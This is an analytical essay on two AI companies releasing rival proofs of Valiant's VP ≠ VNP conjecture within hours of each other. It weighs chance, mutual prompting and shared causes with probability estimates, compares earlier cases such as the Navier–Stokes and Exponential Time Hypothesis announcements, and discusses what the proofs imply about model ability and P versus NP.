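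Similarities between the papers would be most informative in choices that the mathematics doesn't require. Any proof of Valiant's conjecture is likely to use the fact that the permanent is complete for VNP, so finding it in both papers is only weak evidence of a common source. It would be stronger evidence if both introduced the same unusual auxiliary polynomial, or used the same constant where many others would work.

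The Lean code makes the two proofs easier to compare, because it states every lemma precisely. Someone could take the main lemmas of one formalization and check which of them follow in a few lines from those of the other. They would first have to match up the two sets of definitions, but an AI model could do much of this work.

If the comparison turned up a distinctive shared lemma, the next step would be to look for an older source. If there were one, the models' training cut-off dates would show whether each model could have learned the lemma in training. A model whose data ended in June, for instance, could not have learned OpenAI's August bound that way. It could still have found the bound through a web search or in a prompt, so the cut-off dates are useful only together with logs of what each model read while it worked. If there were no older source, the lemma would be the best evidence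 yet that something had passed between the companies. If the comparison found no distinctive shared lemma, the only common origin left would be the published literature and perhaps a rumor.

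## Why the two releases came within hours of each other

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI already had its proof and published it that evening because Anthropic had just published. But none of the early reports quotes OpenAI on the timing, and other explanations also fit.

### Four explanations

The releases may have come close together by chance. Anthropic's release may have prompted OpenAI's, or something outside both companies, such as a rumor or a common deadline, may have set the date. Or the two companies' models may have become good enough at about the same time. Each explanation predicts something different:

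| Explanation | Expected time between the releases | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | anything, rarely a few hours | each company has its own reason for the date |
| One release prompted the other | hours, or days if the proof still needed work | the second company already had a proof, and its staff discussed the rival's paper that afternoon |
| Shared outside cause | hours or a day, in either order | both companies knew the date or heard the rumor beforehand |
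| Models became able at the same time | weeks or months | the companies keep solving the same problems in the same season |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Improving models are the natural explanation for why both companies had a proof in the same autumn, after 47 years in which nobody had one, but they don't explain why the releases were only hours apart. If the gap between two models finding their proofs is equally likely to be any length up to 30 days, it is under four hours only about 0.6% of the time.

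A shared outside event can lead two companies to announce results at about the same time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold medals in the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other because both had worked on that year's problems. There was no competition for VP ≠ VNP, but Thanksgiving fell on Thursday 26 November, which gave both companies a reason to publish early that week.

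### Release dates and discovery dates

The companies published their proofs 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, but the time between the discoveries is still unknown. Before publishing, each company had to make its proof readable, formalize it and decide that it was ready, which could take days or weeks. If Claude found its proof on 1 November and OpenAI's model found its own on 6 November, for example, then Anthropic took 22 days to publish and OpenAI took 17, and discoveries five days apart led to releases within hours of each other.

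More is known about two earlier cases. The dates in the table are the participants' own:

| | Fluid equations | Exponential Time Hypothesis | VP ≠ VNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published first | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Discovery by the first to publish | 15 August | 16 October | not disclosed |
| Discovery by the second to publish | 5 September (OpenAI) | 16 October (Anthropic) | 6 November (OpenAI) |
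| Time between releases | about 12 hours | less than a day | 3 hours 47 minutes |

In the case of the fluid equations, three weeks between discoveries became half a day between releases.

### The odds of a coincidence

Suppose two companies each publish at a random moment in a period of T hours, independently of each other. One can draw the two times as a point in a square with sides of length T. The points where the times differ by more than four hours form two triangles, which together make a square with sides of length T − 4. So the chance that the releases fall within four hours of each other is

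1 − ((T − 4)/T)²

For 90 days, T is 2,160 and the chance is 0.37%, or 1 in 270. OpenAI says it had no proof before 6 November, so a shorter period may be better. For the 17 days from then until the merges, T is 408 and the chance is about 2%.

Companies don't publish at random moments, however. They mostly publish on working days, and if two releases fall at random times within the same ten-hour working day, the formula with T = 10 gives a 64% chance that they are less than four hours apart. The chance of a coincidence is then 64% divided by the number of working days:

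| When each company might have published | Chance of a gap under four hours |
|---|---|
| Any time in 90 days | 0.37% |
| Working hours in 90 days (about 64 working days) | 1% |
| Any time in the 17 days after 6 November | 2% |
| Working hours from 6 to 23 November (12 working days) | 5% |
| Working hours in the three days before Thanksgiving | 21% |

The choice of period changes the answer by a factor of more than 50, so the figure of 1 in 270 is not very reliable.

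It also applies to one problem and one pair of companies, chosen after the event. If the companies had published rival proofs of ten problems in those 90 days, the chance that at least one pair came within four hours would be 3.6%. With 50 problems it would be 17%, and with 187 about 50%. OpenAI's models have solved many problems, and *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) puts the number for the company's internal model at 372 before late October. But few of these are famous enough for anyone to notice a coincidence, and we don't know how many of them Anthropic's models had also solved.

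More competitors also make a coincidence more likely, because they form more pairs. Five laboratories with proofs of the same theorem would form ten pairs, giving them roughly the same 3.6% chance of a coincidence as two laboratories with proofs of the same ten theorems. Researchers who use the companies' models, such as the two teams in the unclonable encryption case, add more pairs.

Coincidences between different theorems are much more common. If 20 major results come out at random times over 90 days, there is a 51% chance that at least two will appear within four hours of each other. A third major result appeared on 23 November. Aaronson mentions that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the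 network, which nobody had achieved before without randomness. The main ideas came from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. If Anthropic had posted the same algorithm that day, people would be asking about that coincidence instead.

### The Navier–Stokes announcements of September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity, which is internal friction. In the "forced" version of either problem, an outside force, which must be smooth, acts on the fluid.

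Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on such problems, using models from both companies. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the forced Euler equations can develop a singularity. They planned to improve the text before publishing.

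According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August when it heard a rumor on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It then set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems.

OpenAI asked some groups of AI agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also included easier problems, and on one of them, the unforced Euler problem, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes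 equations. Formalizing it in Lean took another 17 hours.

Meanwhile Buckmaster had heard that news of the work was spreading, and on 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. On 6 September, with the Lean proof finished, OpenAI told him about its result and proposed a concurrent release. OpenAI says it learned only in these discussions that his and Alpöge's result concerned the forced Euler equations, not Navier–Stokes. The two sides did not agree on a joint release. Because of the leak, Buckmaster published earlier than he and Alpöge had planned, just before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI announced its result about 12 hours later.

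The two sides also disagree about credit. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on forced Euler but claims credit for Navier–Stokes, though it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Buckmaster questioned whether the company had followed a direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work, and whether their private Codex sessions had played a role. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI rejects both suggestions and says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

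Accounts of the calls on 6 September differ too. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish or to let him write the paper on its result, but without Alpöge as a co-author, because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster says he also heard remarks he took as threats to his career. OpenAI disputes his description of the episode, and The Next Web found no independent account of the calls.

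Both teams built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed singularities by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. However, the combined force was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

This case shows that rivals can influence each other's release dates, and that the second to publish can influence the first. Buckmaster and Alpöge published early because OpenAI knew about their work, and OpenAI had started its own project because of a rumor about theirs. Similarly, Anthropic may have published its proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November because it had heard that OpenAI was about to publish one.

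### The same-day refutations of October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n on-off switches so that a list of conditions, each involving three switches, all hold. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. Both companies' papers refute this with a method that takes

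2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for n = 65,536 and about 0.31 when log n is 1,024.

AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that both companies announced their refutations on Monday 26 October. OpenAI was first, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic released its paper later. Novaknown reports that both companies date the discovery to 16 October.

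There is no evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated the date. Fortnow, Самойлова and Novaknown cover both proofs and mention no agreement, and Самойлова describes the results as independent. OpenAI's choice of date can be explained without Anthropic. Novaknown, citing the journal Science, reports that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. Ten days after 16 October is 26 October. OpenAI also announced two other results that day. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves focus, which its model had found on 18 October (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*).

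Nothing comparable explains Anthropic's release date. Its paper may already have been finished, in which case OpenAI's announcement would have been a good reason to release it.

Anthropic could also have heard about OpenAI's announcement in advance. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes asking outside experts to organize groups to study the new results. According to Novaknown, the three who took on the Exponential Time Hypothesis signed no confidentiality agreement. A journalist preparing a story about both companies could also have passed on the news. There is no direct evidence for either possibility.

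The shared discovery date of 16 October is harder to explain, because a release on 26 October can't have prompted it. Two dates picked at random from a 90-day period would match 1 time in 90. A rumor could have started both searches in the same week, or both companies may have been giving new models the same list of famous problems. The companies also reported the dates themselves, and may have counted different things as the discovery.

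### What a rival gains from knowing

A rough calculation illustrates how a rumor can change a company's decision to try a problem. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone at $6.5 million. If a solution were worth, for example, $50 million to the company in publicity, trying would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above 13%. A company that put its chances at 5% wouldn't try, but it would if a rumor raised its estimate to 30%.

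The rumor doesn't have to be true. When OpenAI heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any. But the rumor led OpenAI to believe the problems were within reach, and its model then solved one of them.

Willison compares this to computer security, where, as Anil Madhavapeddy has pointed out, a rumor of a bug can now be enough for people to find it with AI agents. A bug hunter knows what a successful attack looks like, but OpenAI didn't know whether to look for a proof or a disproof of smoothness, so it had to search for both. There was less doubt about VP ≠ VNP, since nearly everyone expected the two classes to differ.

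A discovery can also cost far less than Navier–Stokes did. According to Novaknown, Anthropic says its model found the algorithm for 3-SAT with 14 million output tokens and no human input. At Astra's price, those tokens would cost $700, and a single agent writing 100 tokens a second would produce them in 39 hours. If VP ≠ VNP took a similar effort, a company that heard of its rival's proof could have found its own within days. A rumor can therefore bring discoveries close together as well as releases. However, the 14 million tokens may not include failed attempts, and neither company has said what its proof of VP ≠ VNP cost.

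### Which explanation fits best

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the timing of the autumn's releases. Even excluding Navier–Stokes, where rivals clearly influenced each other, two famous problems each had rival solutions released within a day of each other. If the companies had published two rival solutions to each of ten famous problems at random times over 90 days, the chance of a gap under 24 hours on at least two problems would have been only about 2%.

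For VP ≠ VNP alone, the answer depends on what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had not published. If OpenAI would have published at a random moment in the 17 days after 6 November, it had about a 1% chance of doing so in the four hours after Anthropic. Suppose a company with a finished proof reacts to a rival's release within four hours half the time. The timing is then about 50 times as likely if Anthropic's release prompted OpenAI's as if the two were independent.

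But OpenAI may have been about to publish anyway. It released nine more papers the next day, including its result on matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026) notes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the matrix multiplication result completes one from OpenAI's October collection, so the company was clearly releasing work in batches. Suppose OpenAI would have released its VP ≠ VNP proof during working hours on the Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday in any case. The chance of the release falling in those four hours was then about 13%, and the timing is only about four times as likely if the release was prompted than if it wasn't.

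The next table shows how the timing changes the probability of a prompted release, for different starting probabilities. It compares a prompted release only with chance.

| Initial probability | If OpenAI would have published at any time in the 17 days | If it would have published in the three days before Thanksgiving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 29% |
| 50% | 98% | 79% |

An initial probability of 50% seems more reasonable than 10%, because OpenAI had shown in September how closely it follows Anthropic's results. It also had a strong reason to react quickly, since a proof of a famous conjecture loses much of its news value once a rival has published one, and loses more with each day of waiting.

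A company that already has a verified Lean proof can respond to a rival's release the same evening and improve the text later. Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that mathematicians had begun to use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. OpenAI's Lean code for VP ≠ VNP omits the bound for border circuits, which could be a sign of haste. But its Lean proof for the Exponential Time Hypothesis also covered less than the paper, even though OpenAI published first that time.

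A shared outside cause would explain the timing just as well. If Thanksgiving had led both companies to choose that Monday, a gap of under four hours would have been more likely than not. But there is no evidence that either company had the holiday in mind, or that both had heard the same rumor. A shared cause also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI held its proof for 17 days, as it says it did, unless the company was waiting for that week.

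OpenAI could settle much of this by showing when it decided to publish. If it had already planned before 13:43 on 23 November to release that evening, Anthropic's merge could not have been the trigger. OpenAI might still have made that plan because it expected Anthropic to publish.

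## What the coincidence shows about the strongest AI models

By the evening of 23 November, two companies had AI-written proofs of a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for 47 years. This suggests that the strongest models can now solve problems of this difficulty, whichever company trains them. It may show only that known methods were enough for this problem and that computers finally searched through them thoroughly. A skeptic could add that companies publish their successes and keep most of their failures private, so two published proofs are a poor guide to what a model usually achieves.

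All three could be true, but they lead to different expectations about what AI will solve next. P versus NP is the natural problem to test them on.

### Two companies with the same ability

A single proof could have been a fluke. A company might have trained one unusually good model, or given an ordinary one a thousand tries and been lucky once. The second proof makes this less plausible. Suppose we compare two estimates of each company's chance of proving VP ≠ VNP with its model, 5% and 50%. A proof from one given company is 10 times as likely under the higher estimate. Proofs from both are 100 times as likely, because the chances multiply to 25% under the higher estimate and 0.25% under the lower.

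The multiplication assumes that the two efforts were independent, which nobody outside the companies can confirm. A rumor that a rival has a proof may persuade a company to try the problem, but its model still has to find one, so a rumor hardly affects what the proofs show about the models' ability. Only copying the argument would undermine that inference, and OpenAI's weaker bound makes copying unlikely.

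Internal models wrote both proofs, but evidence also comes from people outside the companies who use released models. Khanna, Putterman and Song used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to develop a method for minimum spanning trees, which appeared on the same day as the two proofs. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that the main ideas came entirely from the model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked and simplified the argument. The best earlier method without randomness took about n · α(n) steps, where α(n) is at most 4 for any network that could fit in the universe. The improvement therefore makes no practical difference, but the question had been open for decades. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had spent roughly two years on it.

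So the ability exists at two companies, and customers can buy at least some of it. The Imperial College researcher 张 quotes had the same impression. Two companies are still a small sample, and they train their models in similar ways on much of the same text.

### Known tools and a long search

The early descriptions of the proofs mention only tools that were at least partly familiar to mathematicians. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", and rank arguments and Strassen's asymptotic spectrum were also available to anyone working on Valiant's conjecture in 1995.

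Other AI results also suggest that experts had the necessary tools but didn't see how to combine them. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine that he had really tried to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. He and others had worked on it for decades without success. After OpenAI's model found a proof, Barreto wrote a three-page version. Its length suggests that the proof didn't require a new theory. It doesn't mean that Granville had overlooked something obvious, because simplifying a known proof is much easier than finding one.

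AI also builds on people's earlier work, such as Córdoba's in the Navier–Stokes affair. Awan (2026) asks in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* what counts as an AI discovery in such a case. But human mathematicians also rely on earlier work, and they still get credit for their theorems.

A model also has to judge which combinations of techniques are promising, as a mathematician does, because there are too many to try them all. Suppose a proof needs five techniques in the right order, out of a thousand that specialists know. There are 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If each token had tested one sequence, they would have covered about 1 in 7,700.

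How far computation explains the proofs of VP ≠ VNP depends on how many tokens they took, and neither company has released that figure. Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, less than a nine-thousandth of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. A huge search could hardly explain the VP ≠ VNP proofs if they took as few tokens as the refutation, but it would be a much more convincing explanation if they took as many as Navier–Stokes.

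Some AI proofs do seem to contain new tools. One of OpenAI's October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard. Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her text messages from the night of the release. She thought the paper was horribly written and its citations often irrelevant, but she said the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" rather than either of the two she would have expected. A code here is a redundant way of writing down information.

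According to the article by 张, Tom Gur thought the advance in the VP ≠ VNP papers went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, which also counts against the modest reading. He may mean that the compression is new even though the rank argument and the diagonalization are old. Mathematicians could settle this by comparing the proofs in detail with the earlier literature, without help from the companies.

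### The problems AI did not solve

OpenAI's October papers covered 372 problems. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He also wrote that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If those 372 are all the problems it solved, OpenAI gave it more than 3,720, and it failed to solve at least 3,348 of them.

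The success rate was below 10%, but these were open research problems, many of them famous, and no mathematician solves one in ten of those. The rate is more useful as a correction for readers who have seen only the papers with the 372 solutions, which give the impression that the model never fails.

The rate also appears to have risen quickly. Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI without progress. If "hundreds" meant 200, the success rate would be about 0.5%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one is an impression of everybody's attempts and the later one covers a single company's list.

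Repeated attempts make published proofs even harder to interpret. If a single run succeeds with probability q, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Chance that one run succeeds | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

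If two companies' models each failed 99 times out of 100, and each company made 500 attempts, both companies would nearly always get a proof. The coincidence is therefore good evidence that both companies can get such a proof, but weak evidence that either model finds one reliably. Unreliability matters less for mathematical proofs than elsewhere because Lean automatically rejects the failures, whereas a model that gave good medical advice once in a hundred tries would be useless.

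Neither company has disclosed how many attempts it made on VP ≠ VNP, how long they took or what they cost. Apart from Anthropic's remark about the presentation, neither has described what its staff did. Fortnow's post of 3 December doesn't include any of this information either. Both companies disclosed more about earlier results. Anthropic said that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, and OpenAI said that Navier–Stokes took 88 hours.

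What the companies publish also depends on what they want to advertise. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found the proof after a prompt told it not to give up. A company launching a model has little reason to list the conjectures the model couldn't prove.

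Companies do sometimes publish a failure. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked Claude in the summer to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. When Anthropic published this on 10 August, it wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Claude and Alpöge finished a proof 14 weeks later, on 16 November. So even a complete list of failures would have gone out of date quickly.

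Successes can stay unpublished too. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, a comic dialogue with a financial journalist, writes that he has specific information about a coming breakthrough by the AI laboratories in theoretical cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. He says it won't immediately endanger any system now in use. He has also heard rumors of more dangerous results, which he takes seriously because many earlier rumors about the laboratories' mathematics were correct. The public record therefore leaves out both failures and successes, which makes the models look more reliable than they are and may also make the best of them look weaker.

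### Whether P versus NP is next

If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP reflect a general ability, AI might soon settle P versus NP. But it might not if VP ≠ VNP was simply within reach of known tools, because no known tool seems to work on P versus NP. The first two complexity theorists to react disagree on this, although both believe that P ≠ NP.

Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96%, or from 19:1 to 24:1 in odds. He therefore treated the news as about 1.26 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP. A modest update makes sense because nearly everyone already expected VP ≠ VNP, and it could have been true even if P = NP. The earlier refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had moved him further in the other direction, from about 32:1 to 19:1, because it showed that some NP problems are easier than people had thought.

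None of these numbers is a forecast that AI will find a proof. Aaronson gives no probability for that and only refuses to rule out an early date. Valiant's problem was supposed to be the warmup, and Aaronson is sure the AI companies have noticed what comes after it. Recent experience also supports his caution about long forecasts. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls someone asking at dinner whether an AI proof of that hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line. He woke the next morning to news of the full proof.

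The next day's result on matrix multiplication, which rules out methods substantially faster than n^2.25, gave Aaronson another reason. He had never expected proving any such lower bound above n² to be "all that much easier than P ≠ NP". Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that matrices could be multiplied in about n² steps.

Fortnow has said since June that he doesn't expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by man or machine. He repeats this in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, and says he would be happy to be wrong. He is doubtful mainly because a proof has to rule out every fast algorithm, however strange. In Computational Complexity he gives an example from his colleague Bill Gasarch, a method for checking whether a social network contains k people who are all friends with each other. It computes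 the eigenvalues of the network's friendship table, which are numbers that describe the table as a whole, and checks whether two of them in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. The method is nonsense, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many others that have no visible connection to friendship.

The bounds that AI has just proved for the permanent and for matrix multiplication also rule out infinitely many methods, but those methods only add and multiply. Ordinary programs can do much more, and Fortnow and Varun Kanade both think that P versus NP needs new techniques.

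Fortnow's other technical argument is that diagonalization and simulation cannot settle P versus NP, because of the oracle results of Baker, Gill and Solovay. Both November proofs end with diagonalization. He is right about arguments that would still work with every oracle, but complexity theorists know proofs that wouldn't. Computational Complexity mentions the theorem that IP = PSPACE, which states that a questioner with random numbers can check, by interrogating an all-powerful but untrusted prover, exactly the answers that a computer could find with a polynomial amount of memory. A proof of P ≠ NP could in principle combine diagonalization with an ingredient like the one behind that theorem. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this ingredient itself isn't enough, so a model would have to find another.

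These arguments are good reasons not to expect the November methods to carry over, but weaker reasons to think the question won't be settled within a lifetime. A reader named Patrick objected in a comment on the December post that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of research in months or days, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people couldn't settle the question in centuries either. Patrick gave the example of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. A proof had to deal with all possible arrangements, which must once have seemed hopeless, but mathematicians eventually found one using techniques that didn't exist when Kepler made the conjecture.

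Fortnow compares using AI on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. But the descendants of cavemen did reach it, after many generations had each built on what earlier ones learned. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether AI can build on its own results in the same way, and how fast. One of Fortnow's reasons in June was that a huge chasm separated the combinatorial problems AI had solved from the Millennium Prize problems. That reason no longer holds, because AI has since solved Navier–Stokes and proved the Riemann hypothesis. It seems most reasonable to accept his account of the obstacles but leave the date open, as Aaronson does.

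A proof settling P versus NP soon would be strong evidence for a general ability, but another year without one would hardly count against it. Fortnow's June post contains easier targets. One is to show that any problem a fast algorithm can solve using random numbers can be solved without them in less than exponential time. Another is to show that satisfiability has no algorithm that runs in about n² steps. He called both "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP and predicted that people who tried them would fail anyway. By October OpenAI's model had proved a result related to the first target, removing the randomness from algorithms that use very little memory. If AI reaches either target, the obstacles are easier to overcome than Fortnow thinks.

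### What would separate the explanations

The most useful thing the companies could publish would be success rates on a list of problems fixed in advance. Medical researchers register trials before starting them for the same reason, so that they can't just leave out a disappointing result. The companies should also report how many runs they gave each problem and how much computation those runs used.

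If both companies had results on the same list, one could also estimate how many problems are within the models' reach. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch 100, mark them and put them back, and if 20 of the next 100 fish have a mark, the lake holds about 100 · 100 / 20 = 500. Suppose Anthropic had tried OpenAI's list of about 3,720 problems and solved 200, including 150 of the 372 that OpenAI solved. The number within reach would then be about 372 · 200 / 150, or roughly 500. The models would have solved most of the problems they can, and the remaining ones would need something new. If the overlap were only 20, the estimate would be 3,720, the whole list, and more runs would keep producing solutions. These estimates would tend to be too low, because the method assumes that all problems within reach are equally likely to be solved, while both companies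 solve the easier ones first.

A proof from a third laboratory would help to show that the ability isn't limited to two companies, but since 23 November that laboratory would also have to show that its model hadn't seen either paper. This is easier to show for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already available when the papers came out, so that version can't have learned them in training. Anyone could give it the conjecture with web access turned off and have Lean check its answers against a formal statement fixed beforehand.

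Such an experiment might not be very expensive. If a run cost about $700, as estimated for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, 100 runs would cost $70,000. One success would show that a released model can prove the theorem without help from the companies' staff. If all 100 runs failed, one could be 95% confident that the success rate at that budget was below about 3%. That would mean either that the internal models were considerably stronger than the public one or that the companies used far more computation on the problem.
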